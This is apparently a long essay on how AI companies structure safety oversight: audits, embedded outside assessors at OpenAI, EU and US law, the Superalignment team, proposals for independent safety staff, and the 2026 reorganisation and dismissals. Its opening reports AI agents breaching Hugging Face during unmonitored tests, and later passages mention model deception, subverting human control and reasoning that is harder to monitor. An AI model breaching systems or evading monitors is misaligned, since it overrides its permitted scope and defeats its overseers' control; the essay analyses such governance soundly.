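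The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for auditing systems. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could have found the gap in monitoring from a list of unmonitored tests, without needing to understand the agents.

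A company can hire its own auditors, contract out the whole audit, or appoint an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement, because the company can restrict its most sensitive material to insiders while outsiders add independence. That seems sensible for a field with few qualified people, although an internal chief auditor is the person management has the most opportunity to influence.

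Deciding how often to hold reviews is harder for an AI company than for a bank. Reviews can be annual, quarterly, ad hoc or continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual review of a model's safeguards could miss two or three releases. They recommend different schedules for different subjects. For example, a company might check its escalation rules once a year and its model tests much more often.

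Finally, a company has to decide what auditors may see. Access can range from policies and organization charts to internal reports, staff interviews, incident records, logs and code. Auditors who see only the paperwork will mostly learn whether it is in order. Wider access produces better evidence but also creates more opportunities for leaks or theft, which the paper suggests limiting with secure rooms, access tiers and time limits. All of this is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works at a frontier AI company. Existing outside checks mostly cover particular model tests and security certificates, and the paper found little evidence that they extend to a developer's governance as a whole.

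For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 (55 percent) replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 proposed practices, including a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal audit. Agreement was highest, at 98 percent, for practices such as pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party model audits. Because respondents supported every proposal, the survey is little help in deciding which to adopt first. GovAI also chose whom to ask, and the responses date from the spring of 2023, before the crisis at OpenAI and before most companies had published a safety framework. Support for a board risk committee also doesn't show that respondents thought safety researchers should report to it.

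### Outside assessors inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with access to some of its internal systems. The assessors don't report to OpenAI's CEO, and at least one of them has a direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating by models. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also raise disputes about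 access with executives and the committee, and can go to the committee directly if that doesn't settle them. OpenAI's 2023 board had no comparable source of information.

The conditions are still restrictive. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

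Critics have compared this with the "employee-like access" that Altman promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks OpenAI picked four good partners and deserves credit for starting, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. To him, Goodfire's part, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, looks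 a lot like contract work.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

For the board, the limits on talking to staff are a bigger weakness than the limits on publishing. The committee can read confidential reports that the public can't, but those reports can't include what assessors never heard. An outsider would probably have learned of something like the May sighting of the message board by talking to an engineer. Assessors also can only advise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot began, warned that such programs may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

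### What the law asks

The EU comes closest to regulating reporting lines. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, at every level of the company. A supervisory board or another suitable independent body oversees the risk. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not run the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development. Another person, such as a head of internal audit, gives the overseeing body assurance that the processes are adequate.

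This is roughly the three lines model that banks use. The ban on combining the second role with research is strict by the industry's standards. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer, unless the company gives the Code's role to another executive. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. But the Code doesn't require the risk executive to report to the board rather than to the CEO. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the Code also lets companies decide how to organize the assurance work and whether to bring in outsiders.

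California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, which must include a description of the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The law doesn't specify what those practices must be, so a company could comply by describing a safety team that answers only to the CEO.

The law is more specific about warnings from staff. Large developers must give employees who work on the risks of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not share it with that person. These rules make part of the *Right to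 Warn* letter's second principle a legal duty, and make it harder for a director to claim that nobody told the board. However, if an employee reports a danger a week before a launch, a quarterly update could reach the board after the launch. The July break-in took place within about two months of the first sighting, which is also less than a quarter.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. It has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. None of the three texts requires a safety team to report to the board or forbids it to report to the CEO.

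Disclosure rules can also lead companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking its published framework, and Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI responded by writing a narrower one. The Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the SAG's duties, which appear only in the older Preparedness Framework, so the state would find it harder to enforce OpenAI's rules on who judges a model.

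## Who hires, funds, reorganises and dismisses safety staff

Even a board that can halt a release and gets good information depends on safety staff it usually doesn't employ. Executives hire them, give them computing power, and can move or dismiss them. OpenAI has the longest public record of such decisions, so most of the evidence comes from there.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It was part of the company's research organization. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the field that tries to make models do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

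Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

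Later in May, people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent, and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. But it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The 20 percent applied to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, so after ten months the company could say that most of it was still to come. OpenAI was also buying chips quickly, so the promised amount shrank every month as a share of its total computing power.

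More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, said that about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*), though this is one critic's count. Kokotajlo thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures, and added that some of the Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

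The episode shows that management can underfund a safety team and then close it without asking anyone outside management. Nobody has tried a reporting line to the board, so it is unclear whether one would have saved the team, and there is some reason to doubt it. Sutskever was a director until November 2023, so for its first four months the team had a closer connection to the board than any reporting line would have given it. The team also did long-term research and didn't rule on releases. A right to take alarming test results to the directors would not have got it more chips, but a budget that only the board could cut might have.

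### Caputo's proposal

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the most detailed case for moving safety staff out of the CEO's control. Caputo argues that oversight has to work both on the board and in the teams below it, and that a board committee achieves little if the teams aren't independent too.

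In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and the board. If the team saw a risk and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing. The CEO had to consult the board before appointing the SAG's members, but nothing in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework protected them from removal, and their one-year terms left little time to build institutional memory. The board therefore relied on people the CEO had chosen for the information it needed to oversee the CEO.

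Caputo proposes four changes:

- The safety groups would report directly to the board or a similar body.
- The board would ratify appointments to them, where before the CEO only had to consult it.
- Members would have protection from removal.
- A separate pot of money, which didn't depend on the company's growth, would pay for their work.

OpenAI adopted none of this in its April 2025 framework.

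These changes are modelled on independent US government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself from interest on government securities. A president who controlled it directly might overheat the economy before every election.

The analogy between agency officials and safety officers is weakest on enforcement. Congress creates an agency's protections by statute, and an official whom the president removes unlawfully can sue. A company's directors could grant a safety officer similar protection and withdraw it at their next meeting, unless they had put it in a contract or an agreement with a state. The rule that stops European banks from removing a head of risk without the directors' approval is a closer precedent, because it already applies inside companies and a regulator enforces it.

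A protected fund could pay the SAG's salaries, but tests of a frontier model also need computing power, which the company rations. Staff who own OpenAI stock would still get richer as the company grew. Even with all of Caputo's protections, the SAG would only give advice, whereas the Federal Reserve sets interest rates itself.

Caputo concedes that independent safety groups would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. For similar reasons, courts have become less willing to let agencies constrain a president. Caputo traces this trend to *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the head of a consumer finance regulator at will. These objections are weaker inside a company, because voters choose a president to serve the whole public, whereas a CEO also has to make a profit, which can conflict with serving the public.

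### OpenAI's reorganization in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff further into the research organization. Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The head of safety systems therefore answers, through Glaese, to the executive in charge of developing the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

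The change puts the staff who write safety findings under a manager with research goals to meet, although the SAG and the SSC keep their powers on paper. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research, so OpenAI presumably needs somebody other than Glaese or Chen in that role.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, and told The Next Web in August that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, as Constantin points out, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that still amounts to a team. For a director, it matters more whether anyone has an overall view of the risks. In OpenAI's account that person is Jain, who was only an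 interim appointee in July. OpenAI also had a head of preparedness at the time of the reorganization, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but OpenAI's August statement didn't mention that post.

These changes followed several others. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The company disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. That team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, left in July, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August.

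This turnover isn't good evidence that OpenAI was singling out safety staff. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, and one of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The turnover does make oversight harder, because directors have to keep working out whom to ask.

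### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Wang co-led work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It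 did not publish specific examples.

The researchers gave different accounts of why they were dismissed. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. He was told, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, although she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message but reported it within minutes.

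In their letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story about a new model to the press. They wrote that Balesni had talked to directors and top executives about his work with other companies, and had checked in with his managers throughout. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR, has not come true so far, since METR was one of the four groups that OpenAI admitted in November.

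An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees, and the researchers had an interest in presenting their own conduct favorably. But staff who had investigated one of the company's worst safety failures lost their jobs, and the public doesn't know whether any director examined the reasons beforehand. Whichever side was right, a rule requiring the SSC's consent to the dismissals would have made management show its evidence to someone independent.

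However, a rule copied from banking would not have covered these three people, because banks protect the head of risk and none of the three led OpenAI's safety staff. By Korbak's account, the head of safety delivered his dismissal, so making that person answer to the board might not have saved his job either. Extending protection to every researcher would leave the SSC judging employment disputes, which part-time directors would do badly. A narrower rule might require management to give the SSC written reasons before dismissing anyone who had worked on a safety investigation in the past year or so.

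In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that OpenAI had formally warned him for giving board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, staff need explicit permission to talk to directors as well as a way to reach them.

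### The case for keeping safety under management

Chen argued for the July reorganisation on the grounds that safety staff should influence a model while the company is still building it. He wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

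This is a strong argument, because developers can't easily fix some problems just before a release. Before his dismissal, Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Choices made during training can cause such problems, and a reviewer who sees only the finished model may have to either accept the problem or ask for months of new work. A researcher who attends the training meetings might prevent the problem.

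Critics reply, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different jobs. Early involvement helps the people who design safeguards, but the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough have a conflict of interest if they report to a research manager with a launch date to meet. Faster releases probably make that conflict worse.

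A second argument is that directors cannot run a technical team. They meet a few times a year, and somebody has to decide which experiments come first, who needs more chips and whether a young researcher is doing well. Directors would make these decisions slowly, and in practice the head of safety might have no real supervisor. Dual reporting avoids most of this, since the CEO manages the daily work and the directors approve only the appointment, pay and removal of one or two people. But the directors still need a way to judge those people without relying on the CEO's assessment, which is what Silicon Valley Bank's directors relied on.

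Safety staff might also lose access to information if engineers came to see them as the board's inspectors. An engineer who would otherwise mention a strange test result over lunch may keep quiet if the remark could end up in a report to directors. The October dispute suggests that OpenAI's management is sensitive about where information goes, though directors, unlike METR, are insiders who owe the company duties of confidentiality. A company can give safety staff a written right to see test results, as it can for internal auditors, but it can't write a rule that makes engineers talk to them informally. This risk seems real and is a good reason to keep the number of people who report to the board small.

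Giving a safety official a veto might also change who gets the job. A CEO whose head of safety can block a launch has a reason to choose someone agreeable. Without the veto, the CEO might accept a more cautious or more perceptive critic, who would have to rely on persuasion. The veto could therefore leave the company with a powerful official who spots fewer problems. Board approval of the appointment reduces this risk, but only if directors are willing to reject the CEO's candidates. Another solution is to let a board committee hold the power to halt a release, as OpenAI does, so that the official only has to find and report problems.

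David Robinson's criticism applies to both sides. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, telling Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

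If Robinson is right, a new reporting line could become one more procedure that people rush through. But he also wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster, and those backups depend partly on how a company is organized. Culture also depends on whom a company promotes and dismisses. Employees who see a colleague dismissed after arguing about safety will conclude that such arguments are risky, whatever the official policy is. Protection from dismissal could therefore improve the culture a little, although it wouldn't give anyone more time before a launch.

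### Separating the judges from the builders

These arguments support a middle position. Chen's argument is strongest for research on safer training methods and for building safeguards, so that work would stay under management. The few people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release would answer to the board as well as the CEO. At OpenAI these would be the chair of the SAG and whoever leads the tests for catastrophic risks. The CEO would nominate them and manage their daily work. The SSC would approve their appointment, pay and removal, and would hear from them directly whenever the CEO overruled their advice.

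This would take fairly little of the directors' time, since they would have to know only two or three people well and could leave the rest of the safety staff to executives. It would also fix the main fault Caputo identified, because the CEO could no longer replace the board's sources of information at will.

Separating the people who build safeguards from the people who judge them is harder in practice. The researchers who understand a safeguard best are often the ones who built it, and a small company may not have a second group able to judge their work. A company could let people move between the two jobs but bar them from ruling on any safeguard they helped build. OpenAI would also have to partly undo its July reorganization, which put builders and judges under the same vice president.

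The middle position would not have helped the Superalignment team, which developed methods and did not judge releases. The CEO could still deny such a team computing power or close it. A board that wanted to protect long-term research could set a minimum annual budget for it and require the CEO to explain any shortfall, just as a bank's board limits risk without running the trading desk.
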